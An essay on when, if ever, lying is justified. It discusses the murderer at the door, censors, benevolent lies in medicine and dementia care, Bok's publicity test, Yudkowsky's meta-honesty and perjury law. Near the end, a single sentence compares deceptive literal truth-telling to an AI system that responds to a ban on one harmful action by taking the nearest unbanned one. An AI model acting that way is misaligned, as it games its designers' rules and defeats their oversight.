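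Changing the details supports this. Suppose the child is a stranger's newborn baby, left on the doorstep an hour ago, or the housewife habitually lies to her own family. She would be just as right to lie to the official, though she has no truthful relationship to protect. MacIntyre could reply that the baby will need such relationships later and must survive to have them. That is true, but protecting almost anything worthwhile could then count as protecting truthful relationships, and we would learn little about honesty from the rule. The rule also doesn't settle which attacks are unjust. A family of smugglers may be truthful with one another and regard the customs officer as an aggressor, so MacIntyre needs a separate account of unjust attacks to rule out their lies.

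Lying to a censor can be a clearer case of departing from literal truth for the sake of honesty. Suppose a reporter in an occupied city has counted the dead after a massacre that the official newspapers deny. The censor asks what is in the parcel she is sending to the printer, and she tells him it is a cookery book. He lets it through, and thousands of people learn what happened. She lied so that they could know the truth, which would justify the lie even if no further lives depended on it, but not if her report were false. The housewife's lie, by contrast, would have been right even if nobody had learned anything from it.

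The reporter still leaves the censor with a false belief. If the purpose of honesty is true belief, what the readers learn can make up for that. If the purpose is to respect each hearer's right not to be deceived, her defender must also argue that the censor has forfeited his right by using what he learns to keep others ignorant. Deceiving the censor also weakens readers' trust somewhat, because they may wonder whether she would lie to them for a good cause. She can reduce this doubt by explaining, when it is safe, how the report got out.

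### When others have corrupted the practice

Schapiro (2006), in *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances*, tries to accommodate cases like that of the murderer within Kant's ethics without making everything depend on consequences. She holds that actions can be right or wrong in themselves, but that bad circumstances can still corrupt them. Following a rule may defeat its purpose if other people have corrupted the shared practice it belongs to.

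A custom in football shows how this could happen. When a player is hurt, his opponents often kick the ball out of play so that he can be treated, and his team then gives the ball back. If one team starts faking injuries to stop attacks, opponents who still kick the ball out follow the custom but defeat its purpose. Similarly, a truthful answer normally helps someone decide for himself what to do in light of the facts. The murderer would use the answer to kill his victim, who could then make no such decisions. A householder who tells him the truth therefore keeps only the outward form of an honest exchange.

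This explanation comes closer than MacIntyre's to describing a departure from literal truth for honesty's sake, because it depends on what truth-telling is for. But it shows only that the householder does not owe the murderer a truthful answer. It gives him no reason to send the murderer the wrong way if silence would protect his friend just as well. When silence would give the hiding place away, his reason for lying is to save his friend's life.

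Cholbi (2013), in *The Constitutive Approach to Kantian Rigorism*, objects that Schapiro's approach would justify many dubious exceptions. Most of the haulier's customers exaggerate, for example, so any one of them could say that the others have already corrupted the practice of giving numbers and that he may as well lie too. Job applicants could say the same about their CVs. People easily believe that everyone else is cheating, and somebody who starts telling the truth can often repair a corrupted practice.

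Cholbi proposes looking instead at the "fine print" of what a person is doing and why. Lying to a man who is forcing you to help him kill someone is a different policy from lying whenever other people lie, and the first may be permissible even if the second is not. This approach handles the case of the haulier's customers better. But a liar who wants an exception can usually describe his situation so narrowly that the description covers hardly anyone else.

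Shiffrin argues that a false answer to the murderer is not a lie, because the context suspends the usual presumption of truthfulness. The murderer cannot reasonably expect anyone to cooperate in a murder, so he has no claim to treat what the householder says about the victim as sincere. But the householder still wants him to believe the answer, since it protects the victim only if he does. Shiffrin therefore has to justify the deception separately, which is easy when the victim would otherwise be killed.

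The suspension depends on reasons that other people could recognise, so a householder cannot privately decide that it applies to every visitor he dislikes. It also covers only what would help the murderer do wrong. Suppose the police surround the house and promise not to shoot the murderer if he comes out unarmed, and the householder passes this on. The murderer needs to be able to believe the householder, or nobody will ever talk him into giving himself up. Similarly, the laws of war allow soldiers to camouflage a tank but not to pretend to surrender in order to ambush the enemy, because soldiers who expected that trick would stop accepting surrenders.

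Constant said only that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, and his principle works best when we apply it to one question at a time. If we read it broadly, so that murderers have no right to any truth at all, it sets no limits on lying to them, and a lie about the promise would be no worse than a lie about the hiding place.

### A rule without exceptions, and no blame for breaking it

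A recent proposal in the Kantian tradition keeps the rule against lying absolute but excuses some people who break it. On this view, the householder faces a real conflict between his duty not to lie and his duty to help someone in desperate need. Anyone who breaks a moral rule is responsible by default, but a good enough reason can exempt him from all or part of the blame. The householder's reason is that he had no better option, since being killed is a far worse violation of a person than being misinformed. Anyone else in his position could give the same reason, and he has to be ready to defend it if challenged.

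The proposal explains why we expect someone who lies to explain himself even when we think he did well. It also allows for partial blame. Just as a man may use too much force against a minor attack, a householder may tell a much bigger lie than he needs to, perhaps by accusing an innocent neighbour of hiding the fugitive.

But exemption is a strange way to describe what the householder deserves. We usually exempt people from blame because they could not control what they did or did not know what they were doing. The householder knew what he was doing, and we would advise the next person to do the same. The proposal allows for this by treating the lie as a permissible choice that is still contrary to the rule. Yet if we can recommend the lie, it is hard to see what the absolute rule still forbids. Saving the friend's life outweighs the duty to be honest, so the duty is overridden, though the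 lie still requires an explanation.

### Kaushika and the schoolboy

The *Mahabharata*, in which Yudhishthira glimpses hell for the half-truth that led to Drona's death, also tells of a man who went to hell for telling the truth. Kaushika, an ascetic of little learning, had vowed never to say anything false. Some people running from robbers hid in a wood near his home. The robbers asked him which way the people had gone, and he told them. The robbers then found the people and killed them.

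Krishna, who tells the story, says that a man in Kaushika's position should keep silent if he can. If he has to speak, or if his silence would make the robbers suspicious, it is better to say something false. Krishna explains that *dharma*, or right conduct, is what sustains living beings, so protecting life overrides telling the truth. He also says that a falsehood can become truth in such a case, which sounds like a claim that the speaker tells no lie. His argument does not need that claim, because his complaint against Kaushika is that people died, and Kaushika's honesty with the robbers does not excuse him.

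Krishna tells this story to stop his friend Arjuna from keeping a vow of his own. Arjuna has sworn to kill anyone who tells him to give up his bow, and his elder brother Yudhishthira has just done so. Arjuna still does not want to break his word, so Krishna advises him to insult Yudhishthira instead, reasoning that disrespect is a kind of death to an elder. Krishna therefore helps Arjuna satisfy the letter of his vow just after condemning Kaushika for keeping to the letter.

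The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer described a teacher who asks a boy in front of the class whether his father often comes home drunk. The father does, but the boy says no. Bonhoeffer worked on the essay in 1943 in a Nazi prison, where he had secrets to keep from his interrogators. He argued that the boy's answer is a lie but contains more truth than a confession would have. In his view, the teacher had no right to expose the family's private life to the class. The boy senses this but can't put it into words, so Bonhoeffer blamed the teacher for the lie.

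Bonhoeffer presents the boy's answer as something like a departure from literal truth for honesty's sake, because he thought that speaking truthfully includes respecting the relationships between the people involved. This stretches the idea of honesty a long way, since the class learns something false about the boy's father from his "no" and doesn't learn that his family's affairs are private. It is clearer to say that loyalty and privacy overrode honesty or, with Constant, that the teacher had no right to an answer. Discussing the murderer's case in his unfinished *Ethics*, Bonhoeffer himself called Kant's conclusion grotesque and held that a responsible person would lie for his friend and accept the guilt of doing so.

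Bonhoeffer thought that a more experienced person could have corrected the teacher without saying anything false. This is difficult, because if the boy says that he would rather not answer, everyone will conclude that his father drinks. Korsgaard likewise argues that refusing to answer the murderer arouses suspicion because people normally answer questions. She suggests that a refusal would reveal nothing in a society where people regularly declined to answer. MacIntyre observes that people who take precautions can usually withhold information without lying. Parents could teach their children to answer every question about home with "you'll have to ask my father", whether or not there was anything to hide. The boy had no such habit and only a moment to think, so it would be harsh to blame him for saying no.

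## Lies told for the hearer's good

Samuel Johnson thought people should put up with some inconvenience to keep their confidence in one another's word, but he allowed a few exceptions. Boswell, in *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, reports a 1784 conversation in which Johnson said that one may lie to a murderer who asks which way a man has gone, because one already has an obligation not to betray the man. But he denied that anyone may lie to a sick man for fear of alarming him. Johnson said the speaker should tell the truth regardless of the consequences, and cannot be sure of them anyway, since bad news might bring the illness to a crisis and cure it. He hated this kind of lie more than any other because he believed people had often told it to him.

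A difference between the two cases could justify Johnson, though his position looks inconsistent because anyone who lies to a murderer is surely thinking about consequences. The householder owes the fugitive protection and owes the murderer no answer, so he wrongs nobody by lying. A doctor owes the sick man an answer as well as care, because the question is about the man's own life and he may want to make a will, end a quarrel or refuse an operation. The doctor can also ask the man what he wants instead of guessing.

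Johnson's personal complaint points to another harm. If his friends told him he was getting better whenever he was in danger, he would take no comfort from hearing it when it was true.

When someone tells a benevolent lie, one meant for the hearer's good, another value usually overrides honesty. Mill, for example, put preventing harm ahead of honesty when he allowed people to keep bad news from someone dangerously ill.

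### How people judge a kind liar

Psychologists call a lie meant to benefit the hearer "prosocial." Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, tested whether people think less of someone who tells one. Participants watched a game in which a sender saw the correct number, 4, and reported a number to a partner, who usually chose whatever number she named. If the partner chose correctly, the sender got $2 and the partner got nothing. If he chose wrongly, she got $1.75 and he got $1. Telling the truth was therefore selfish, and lying cost the sender 25 cents to give her partner a dollar. The 196 participants rated the liar more moral than the truth-teller (5.03 against 4.30 out of 7) but less honest (3.50 against 5.06).

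These ratings fit an override well, because participants thought the kind lie was dishonest, rather than a form of honesty, and admired the sender anyway.

In another of these experiments, with 269 people, some of the lies made no difference to the partner. Participants rated senders who told these lies as less moral than truth-tellers, at 3.62 against 4.64. People preferred a kind liar to a selfish truth-teller, but in a third experiment, with 211 people, they gave the best ratings to senders who could help their partners by telling the truth.

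Ratings of honesty are a poor guide to honesty, though. In the same experiment, participants rated senders who lied to help their partners 3.91 for honesty and senders who lied to help themselves 2.42, although both had reported a false number. Participants seem to have let their liking for the kind liar affect how truthful they thought she was.

Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, then tested whether people trust such liars. In most of these experiments, participants learned what a sender had done in a similar game and then decided whether to pass her some money. Any money they passed would grow, and the sender could return half or keep it all. In the last experiment, some participants instead received a message from the sender saying whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even. They could rely on the message or give up 50 cents to check it. If they relied on it,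 they would earn $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false. The sender would earn the most if they relied on a false message.

| What participants did | After a kind lie | After an unhelpful truth |
|---|---|---|
| Passed money to a sender who had just sent them the message (121 people) | 56% | 32% |
| Passed money to a sender who had sent it to someone else (257 people) | 39% | 21% |
| Passed money when the lie had cost the sender nothing or had even benefited her (293 people) | 63% | 37% |
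| Passed money after seeing four of the sender's past choices (262 people) | 57% | 40% |
| Relied on the sender's word after seeing the same four choices (195 people) | 37% | 57% |

The last two rows matter most here. After seeing the same history of kind lies, people were more willing to trust the sender with their money but less willing to believe what she told them. Mill and Williams were mainly concerned with trust in what people say, and so was Johnson on his sickbed, who presumably never doubted that his friends wished him well.

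Senders earned goodwill by being kind, whether they lied or told the truth. In an experiment with 974 people, 71% passed money to senders who had helped by lying and 66% to senders who had helped by telling the truth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The games leave out much of what makes a kind lie difficult. The partner wanted the number only to win money, so he lost nothing he cared about when the sender misreported it. Participants also knew exactly what the sender was trying to do, whereas a patient who discovers that his doctor lied has to guess whether she was sparing his feelings or avoiding an awkward conversation. Levine and Schweitzer themselves cite research by Wang and Murnighan, who found that people can see a lie to a patient as unkind and lose trust in the liar, even when she meant well.

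### Wanting to be deceived

Perhaps a lie does the hearer no wrong if he would rather hear it. Emma Levine's *Community standards of deception* (2022) found that people accept deception, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, Levine's business school, harm is unnecessary when the truth would cause pain without teaching the hearer anything or helping him later. Most participants accepted lies to people who were near death or emotionally fragile, and lies about things the hearer could not control.

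In one experiment, participants judged a case in which a manager had a list of people who would lose their jobs within a month. An employee on the list dropped in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought the manager could lie to him. When they learned that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% thought so.

Only a bare majority of participants said that the truth could wait, and what people find acceptable may differ from what the employee is entitled to. He might want to know before he pays for an expensive honeymoon, for example. Those participants were judging his interests from a one-paragraph story, and the manager would be judging them from a brief chat in an office.

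Levine also asked people to imagine being the person lied to, and most still approved of the lie when the truth would hurt badly and do little good. One participant wanted friends to tell her honestly whether she looked all right before a night out, while she could still change her clothes. If she asked once they were at the bar, she wanted them to say yes whatever they thought.

This is a sensible wish, but it is hard to grant openly. If she remembers telling her friends about it, their "yes" in the bar gives her no information. She may still enjoy hearing it, as people enjoy other polite formulas, but to be comforted by believing it, she has to forget the arrangement or hope that they happen to mean it. If her friends have only guessed that she would want a lie, they are relying on consent she never gave. Their guess might be good if they have known her for years, but a doctor who has just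 met his patient has much less to go on.

People also seem to judge a speaker's general policy on honesty differently from his conduct in a particular case. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) observes that people readily justify a specific deception if they think it prevents harm, and argues that studies of single acts reveal little about how people regard honesty itself. Someone can approve of the manager's lie and still not want to work for a manager who lies to staff whenever he thinks it kinder.

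### How much harm does the truth do?

A benevolent liar predicts that the truth would hurt. Johnson doubted that anyone could predict this reliably, and there is some evidence that people overestimate the hurt. *You can handle the truth* (Levine and Cohen, 2018) compared what people expected from honest conversations with what happened when they had them.

In a field experiment described by Chicago Booth, some participants had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days, while others had to be kind or pay attention to how they communicated. In one laboratory experiment, participants answered difficult personal questions honestly with someone close to them, and in another they gave that person negative feedback. The University of Chicago's *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports that, across the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought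 participants closer to others than they had expected. Listeners also reacted less badly than speakers had feared.

This weakens the usual excuse for small lies. Someone who calls a dull evening wonderful for fear that the truth would ruin a friendship is probably overestimating the danger. But the participants could choose their words and, in ordinary life, their topics too. No participant had to tell a bride that her dress was ugly as she walked into the church, and people who generally overestimate the harm of honesty could still predict it correctly in a case like that.

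In *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, Le, Chee and Shimshock (2025) combined people's reports of their own honesty with ratings by observers. Couples did better when partners were honest, and also when they merely seemed honest to each other. If an impression of honesty brings the same benefits as honesty, a couple's happiness is not good evidence that either partner has heard the truth.

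Le and Chopik reviewed this research and conclude that honest feedback tends to strengthen relationships when people give it in a way the recipient can take in. They leave room for prosocial lies where honesty would do needless harm, such as when someone dislikes a gift. But people can often keep that dislike to themselves without lying. They can truthfully thank the giver for remembering their birthday, and usually nobody asks whether they like the gift.

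### True impressions in medicine

Levine and Schweitzer cite a 2012 survey by Iezzoni and colleagues in which over 55% of doctors said they had described prognoses more favourably than the facts warranted, and over 10% said they had told patients outright lies.

The Boston physician Richard Cabot had examined this practice more than a century earlier. In *The Use of Truth and Falsehood in Medicine* (1903), he recalled learning as a student that a doctor could lie with a clear conscience if he was sure he was doing it only for the patient's good. Cabot tried telling patients the truth instead, and reported that he had not yet found a case in which a lie did more good than harm. His experience shows that a busy doctor could manage without the lies his colleagues thought indispensable, but he observed only his own patients and had no comparison group, so he could not rule out that some lies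 do more good than harm.

Cabot held that a doctor must try to convey a true impression, and that simply reciting literally true findings may fail to do this. Suppose a doctor hears a harmless murmur in a patient's heart. If she tells him only that he has a heart murmur, he may go home expecting to die. If she says, "Your heart is fine," she leaves out a small irregularity, but he correctly understands that he has nothing to fear. By Cabot's standard, the second answer is more honest, though a strict literalist might object to "fine". If the patient is likely to hear the word "murmur" from another doctor, she can add a sentence to prepare him.

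If the murmur is instead a sign of serious disease, and she uses the same words to spare the patient a bad night, she is telling a benevolent lie. Her tone and kindness may be the same in both cases, but only the first patient ends up with a true belief about his heart. The first answer is the closest thing to an honest lie, but "loose speech" is a better name for it, because the doctor believes what the patient takes her to be asserting.

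The philosopher Jennifer Jackson argued in *Telling the Truth* (1991) that doctors and nurses have the same duty as everyone else not to lie, though it is not absolute. But she denied that they have a general duty to avoid deceiving patients in other ways, unless the deception breaches a trust. David Bakhurst objected in *On Lying and Deceiving* (1992) that lying and other deception are often morally equivalent, and that either is wrong if it infringes the patient's autonomy or dignity. Jackson's condition about trust may bring their views closer together. A patient who asks his doctor a direct question trusts her to answer it, so if she puts him off with a carefully chosen truth, she will usually breach that trust, as she would by lying.

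### Choosing when and how to tell

Many lies that people defend as tactful replace a truth that could have waited. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic asks his surgeon whether everything is all right. She has found a tumour that she could not remove. She could say that the operation went safely, that she has things to discuss with him, and that she will come back in the morning with his wife. He may well guess that the news is bad. But he knows that he hasn't heard it all, he can insist on hearing it now, and nothing she says in the morning will contradict what she said that night. If she says she got everything out, he has no reason to ask more, and someone will later have to tell him about both the tumour and the lie.

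If she says only that the operation went safely and leaves the room, that is true too, but he will probably take it as a full answer. If he does, she has deceived him for a night without lying. Postponing a truth is honest when the hearer can tell that there is more to come, or at least when the speaker doesn't encourage him to think otherwise.

The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* tells doctors to adjust what they disclose to how much a patient can absorb at a given time, and encourages them to find out beforehand how much the patient wants to know. Except in emergencies, it treats withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable. If a patient says he would rather his daughter dealt with the details, his doctor can respect that choice without telling him anything false.

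Levine's manager could also have waited, telling anyone who asked that he would not discuss the reorganisation before the announcement. If he said this to people whose jobs were safe as well, his answer would not reveal whose jobs were at risk. The wedding would go ahead undisturbed. Waiting would be harder to defend if the employee mentioned that he was signing a mortgage that afternoon, because he would be making an irreversible decision without knowing that his job was not safe.

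An honest speaker also has plenty of choice in how to tell the truth. Levine and Schweitzer give the example of a husband who tells his wife that she looks great in an unflattering dress. If they are on holiday and she has nothing else to wear, he may seem kind, but if she could easily change, he may just be impatient to leave. Telling her truthfully that he prefers the blue dress would be useful if she could change into it. If she had left it at home, the remark would be pointless, and he would do better to tell her something else that is true, such as that he is looking forward to the evening.

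### When the hearer cannot keep the truth

Someone who postpones telling a truth assumes that the hearer will be able to take it in later. Carter (2021), in *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, discusses Garth, a man with dementia who can't. His husband has recently died, and although Garth went to the funeral, he keeps asking where his husband is.

Garth's carers could correct him. Carter accepts this at first, because many people with dementia can still learn some new things, and hearing the truth may help Garth to grieve. But if he keeps asking after repeated corrections, each correction is news to him again, and he can't remember it long enough to come to terms with it. Carter cites a study by Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) in which 17 people with Alzheimer's disease watched sad and happy film clips. They soon forgot most of what they had seen, but the feelings persisted.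 Garth may therefore stay miserable after he has forgotten why.

Carter recommends that carers start by working out what Garth needs. If he asks for his husband in an unfamiliar place, he may feel unsafe, and a carer can offer to take him home. If he asks in his own armchair, he may be lonely, and the carer can hold his hand or look through photographs with him. Carter calls this deception by omission, because it leaves Garth's mistake uncorrected. The carer can still be sincere in everything she says. She can join him in what matters to him without asserting that his husband is alive, for example by asking how the two of them met or telling him that he must miss his husband very much.

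The carer then redirects the person by suggesting a walk or a cup of tea. Carter warns against starting with this, since distracting someone who is upset can amount to ignoring him. It works better once he has calmed down and can think about something else.

Carter thinks the carer should go along with Garth's version of events only if these attempts fail, and should then stay as close to the truth as she can. Carter suggests saying, "he can't be with us right now, but he loves you very much." Most of this is nearly true, but it leaves Garth believing that his husband is alive, as a longer story would. The short answer is better for a practical reason, which is that it doesn't send him to the window to wait for a car or commit the next carer to inventing a telephone call. Carter rules out impersonating the husband or taking Garth on a search for him, and accepts that carers will sometimes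 be unable to give Garth what he needs.

Carter defends this approach as a form of respect. Carter argues that insisting on the truth treats Garth as if the abilities he has lost were the ones that mattered, and neglects his ability to feel safe or loved. This is a good argument against repeating the news of a death to him every day, but a weaker one for lying, because a carer can stop correcting Garth without telling him anything false. If she eventually has to lie, she does it to relieve his distress.

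So the lie is not required for the sake of honesty, although less is lost by telling it here than would be lost with Johnson's sick man. A correction can give Garth a true belief for only a few minutes, and he can't use it to plan anything. He can still learn that he is at home, that the woman beside him is fond of him, and that his husband loved him. A carer who stops trying to tell him the facts of the death has no reason to stop telling him these other truths.

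Trust also still matters, though in a different form. Garth may forget what a carer said but remember that she made him uneasy, so a clumsy evasion could damage his trust in her just as a painful correction could. Other people also have to rely on what carers say. If his daughter overhears them telling him that his husband is at the shops, she may wonder whether they tell her the truth about his falls.

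Lying is common in dementia care. James and colleagues surveyed 112 care staff in the north-east of England in 2006, and nearly all said they had lied to residents. They proposed guidelines under which staff would lie only in the resident's interests and would agree on the lie with colleagues and family. These rules make it harder for carers to lie for their own convenience, for example by promising a resident a visit from his husband to get him into the bath. In 2016, an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as they can and move away from it only as far as the person's distress requires.

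Rosalind Abdool argues in a dissertation on deception in care that deceiving a patient is wrong without a strong reason. She considers it defensible only in rare circumstances, often when the patient is declining with no chance of recovery and no alternative offers a better balance of benefit and harm. Garth might meet these conditions on a bad evening but not the next morning. Carter would allow the lie somewhat more readily, but both would expect the carer to try something else first.

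Day and colleagues interviewed people with dementia for a study published in 2011 and found that they could accept lies told in their best interests, though it mattered whether the person would be aware of the lie. Garth's carers could have asked him early in his illness how he wanted them to answer him. That would have been uncomfortable, but they would have had less need to guess, and he would have had a say while he could still understand the question.

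## The case for keeping to the letter

Garth's carers, the householder hiding his friend and the manager with the list of lost jobs all have to decide for themselves whether their case is an exception. People who want a strict rule against false statements can agree that a lie sometimes does more good than the truth, but they object to letting the person about to tell the lie decide when it does. Unlike Kant, they treat the rule as a means to other ends. But they want it entrenched, in Schauer's sense, so that a speaker obeys it even when he is sure it isn't serving those ends.

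### Judging one's own excuses

In her book *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that liars are poor judges of their own lies. As Alexander and Sherwin explain in *Deception in Morality and Law* (2003), she allowed a lie only if the speaker had no alternatives left and could justify it publicly, so that reasonable people affected by it would accept it as legitimate. She did not think it enough for the speaker to weigh the benefits and harms privately, because he will overestimate the benefit, which is immediate and easy to picture, and underestimate the damage to trust, which is remote. Bok also advised against trivial lies, because they lead to more lies and bigger ones.

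Suppose the manager falsely tells the employee on Friday that his job is safe, to avoid spoiling his wedding. In her office, she thinks only about comforting a nervous man. To pass Bok's test, she would have to tell the whole staff that she will call their jobs safe whenever she thinks they would rather not know. They would reply that her reassurances are now useless, and the one about to sign a mortgage would be angry. While preparing her defence, she might also notice that the lie had spared her an unpleasant conversation. The lie to the murderer passes the test easily, since only the murderer would object.

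A speaker who only imagines this public can imagine one that sympathizes with him. The test is harder to cheat if he has to convince real people before he lies. Guidelines for dementia staff, for example, told them to agree on a lie with colleagues and family first.

Hill (2007), in *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles*, takes a related lesson from David Hume. A rule can have built-in exceptions, such as that a promise no longer binds someone if the person he made it to releases him. But a rule stops working as a rule if it makes an exception whenever someone judges that breaking it would do more good. Hill adds that this holds even when the judgement is right, partly because people need assurance about what others will do. A landlord cannot plan around a tenant who will pay the rent unless she finds a better use for the money, however good her judgement is.

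Neither argument supports a rule without exceptions. Bok and Hill both leave room, as Mill did, for a short list of exceptions that people could agree on in advance. They object to a speaker adding to the list during a conversation.

### What a hearer can check

Another reason for strictness concerns the hearer. G. J. Warnock, whom Alexander and Sherwin quote, thought that false beliefs do less damage than the suspicion that someone may be planting them. Deceiving people is easy, and nothing in a speaker's appearance shows whether he is doing it. A phrase meaning "I am not deceiving you now" would not help, since deceivers would use it too.

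A hearer can at least compare a speaker's words with the facts. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client that a fund has never had a losing year, when it has had two. If he claims to follow the rule against saying false things, she can look up the fund's results. If he claims only to leave his clients with an accurate overall picture, he can say that she was exaggerating the risk and that he corrected for this, as the shepherd corrected for the haulier's discount. To test that, she would have to know what he thought she believed. The fund's results show that he said something false, but not that he knew it was false. If the figures were on his desk that morning, though, she has good evidence that he knew.

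When people know that a speaker is willing to lie, they also have less reason to believe the true things she says. Suppose half of the business plans a consultant sees are sound, and she always judges them correctly. If she never says what she believes false, a client whose plan she praises can be certain that it is sound. Now suppose people know that she also praises one in five of the bad plans out of kindness. Out of every hundred plans, she praises fifty good ones and ten bad ones, so her praise is right only five times in six. Sparing ten clients disappointment leaves the fifty with good plans uncertain. Asking her whether she means it won't help, because she would say yes to all sixty.

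This argument is much weaker against narrow exceptions. If the same consultant would lie only to a murderer looking for his victim, her clients can believe her praise as firmly as before, since none of them is in that position. Trust is lost when hearers can't rule out that an exception applies to them, most clearly when the exception allows lies for the hearer's own good.

Alexander and Sherwin consider a modest version of the strict view, on which people should preserve at least the convention that plain assertions of fact are true in the ordinary sense of the words. A speaker could then show that he was serious by asserting something outright, and hearers would have "a safe haven of confidence". They find this weak because the rule is easy to evade. They say a man with three cats can truthfully deny having a cat if by "cat" he means an ageing jazz musician. But the convention covers the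 ordinary sense of the words, and in that sense the man has lied. Their better point is that hearers rely on inference to understand direct statements as well as hints, so the line between the two will sometimes be hard to draw.

Allowing easy evasion may even help preserve the rule against lying. Alexander and Sherwin report that Jonathan Adler, in his 1997 article, described misleading as a "safety valve". Someone who can't bear to answer a question truthfully can evade it with a true but misleading remark, and so has less need to lie. If the rule also forbade such evasion, people might start breaking it routinely.

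### Yudkowsky and Davis on the wizard's code

In two essays, contributors to the online forum LessWrong disagree about how a strict rule affects the person who follows it. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the rule he has long tried to live by: "Don't say things that are literally false." He calls it the wizard's code, after the wizards in an Ursula Le Guin novel. It allows jokes and quotations, because they leave nobody thinking that the speaker believes the words.

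Yudkowsky sees three advantages in the code. People who have watched him keep it will find him easier to believe when something matters, because they have to ask whether he would break a rule he takes very seriously, not just whether he would tell an ordinary lie. Asking whether every sentence is actually true also teaches him to notice small distortions in his own thinking. And he believes the habit is good for his soul, as a kind of respect for the truth.

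Yudkowsky has never urged the code on anyone else. It suits people who are quick with words and can answer "How are you?" with "Getting along" when "Fine" would be false, and people whose living doesn't depend on anyone an odd answer might offend. He cites the paper *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 people. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while the people they were speaking to often thought the opposite. Yudkowsky wondered whether his code was doing more for his own conscience than for anyone else.

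He would also lie to Nazis about Jews in his attic, so he does not follow the code exactly. He considers always refusing to confirm or deny. This works for a navy that won't say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, since it can give the same answer about every submarine. But someone who hid a fugitive last night would also have to refuse to discuss his ordinary evenings, and the police would not accept that.

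His alternative, meta-honesty, is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to be completely honest when asked in what sort of situation one would lie. If a friend has asked Yudkowsky this, and he later says he stayed at home last night, the friend can rule out a trip to the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that, and a secret date, because he would openly refuse to discuss one. The friend can't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive. Pace (2019), in a review of the essay, gives an example of such an answer: he might tell outright falsehoods to free a friend whom a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned.

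Yudkowsky insists that this does not permit people to lie just because they admit that they sometimes do. They should be willing to defend every exception in public as a case where even an unusually honest person ought to lie. This is close to Bok's test but improves on it, because other people can raise the question before the lie as well as afterwards.

Yudkowsky also gives the best argument against his own proposal, which is that people tend to disregard any rule that isn't labelled absolute. In a novel he quotes, a teacher has told his pupil never to kill, and when the pupil finally does, the teacher explains that he only wanted to make him hesitate. If the teacher had listed the exceptions at the start, the pupil might not have hesitated. This is a reason to proclaim a stricter rule than one believes in, which is awkward when the rule is about honesty. Yudkowsky discusses the exceptions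 openly anyway.

Zack Davis replied in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019). He doubts that the code helps anyone think more clearly. The question "is this literally true?" could mean "is it true as my audience will understand it?", which is hard to answer, or "is there some reading on which it is true?", which rules out very little. He says he can hardly remember when he last told an unambiguous lie, and thinks most people seldom need to.

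His main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The State Science Institute wants to discredit a private company's new alloy. Its public statement says that a fissure may possibly appear after heavy use, that nobody can entirely discount some unknown reaction, and that further study would be valuable. Davis imagines the young scientist who has to write this. The tests show that the alloy is better than steel, but his boss expects bad news. The scientist checks that each sentence is literally true before going on to the next, but the public concludes from the statement that the alloy is dangerous.

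Davis argues that if someone has strong reasons to deceive and thinks honesty means not lying, he will get good at implying falsehoods and reporting selectively, while congratulating himself on his honesty. Davis compares this to an AI system that responds to a ban on one harmful action by taking the most similar one its designers haven't banned.

Neither writer offers evidence about how the code affects people over time. Some executives in the paltering survey thought they were being honest, which fits the self-congratulation Davis describes, but the survey doesn't show that a rule against lying made anyone better at misleading.

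Davis also concedes that the rule constrains people most when they are dealing with an enemy, who can then do no worse than pick out damaging truths. Without the rule, the scientist in his example could have written that the alloy cracked after a hundred hours of testing, and a railway company would have had to treat that as a fact. Because the rule binds the scientist, an engineer can still ask him outright whether anyone has ever seen a fissure, just as the car buyer could question a seller who misled but would not lie. The rule therefore does the most good when hearers can ask a follow-up question and insist on an answer.

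### What courts punish

At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for six months. This was true, but he had also had Swiss accounts of his own. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that he had not committed perjury, because a literally true answer is not a false statement, however misleading it is. Alexander and Sherwin suggest that the opportunity for cross-examination may justify this rule. The lawyer could have asked whether Bronston had ever had an account himself, and if he had said no, he would have been guilty of perjury.

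The Court took a similar view of statements made outside court in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Daley Thompson, a Chicago alderman, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. The bank failed, and a company collecting its debts claimed that he owed more than $269,000 with interest. According to The Hill, Thompson told the company's customer service line that he had borrowed $110,000 and did not mention the other two loans, which came to $109,000. A jury convicted him of making false statements, and he served four months in prison. He argued, in Capitol Fax's (2025) summary, that he had said only that he borrowed $110,000, not that this was all he owed.

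All nine justices agreed with Thompson about the law. The statute forbids "any false statement". According to Bloomberg Law (2025), the Court reasoned that the statute does not use the word "misleading" and that a misleading statement can be true. The Court set aside the appeal court's decision but did not clear Thompson. It sent the case back for the judges there to consider whether "a reasonable jury could find that Thompson's statements were false", as quoted by NBC Chicago.

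Two justices wrote separately about what should happen next. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* reports that Justice Alito stressed that context matters when deciding whether a misleading statement is also false. Justice Jackson pointed out that the trial judge had asked the jury only about false statements, so she thought the appeals court had little to do except uphold the verdict.

Their remarks show that keeping to the letter does not mean ignoring the conversation. A man who calls to dispute a bill for $269,000 and says "I borrowed $110,000" is arguably stating the whole amount, just as someone who says he has two children is usually saying that he doesn't have three. If so, the caller's statement is false, and he could be guilty under a rule that punishes only falsehood.

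The law of fraud goes further. Alexander and Sherwin explain that someone can sue for deceit over a statement that is literally true but creates a false impression, and that courts treat a half-truth like a false statement. The Model Penal Code, draft criminal laws that American legislatures can adopt, makes it theft to obtain property by deception, which includes deliberately creating a false impression. The man who sold a car by talking about one cold morning could be sued, even though saying the same thing in court would not be perjury.

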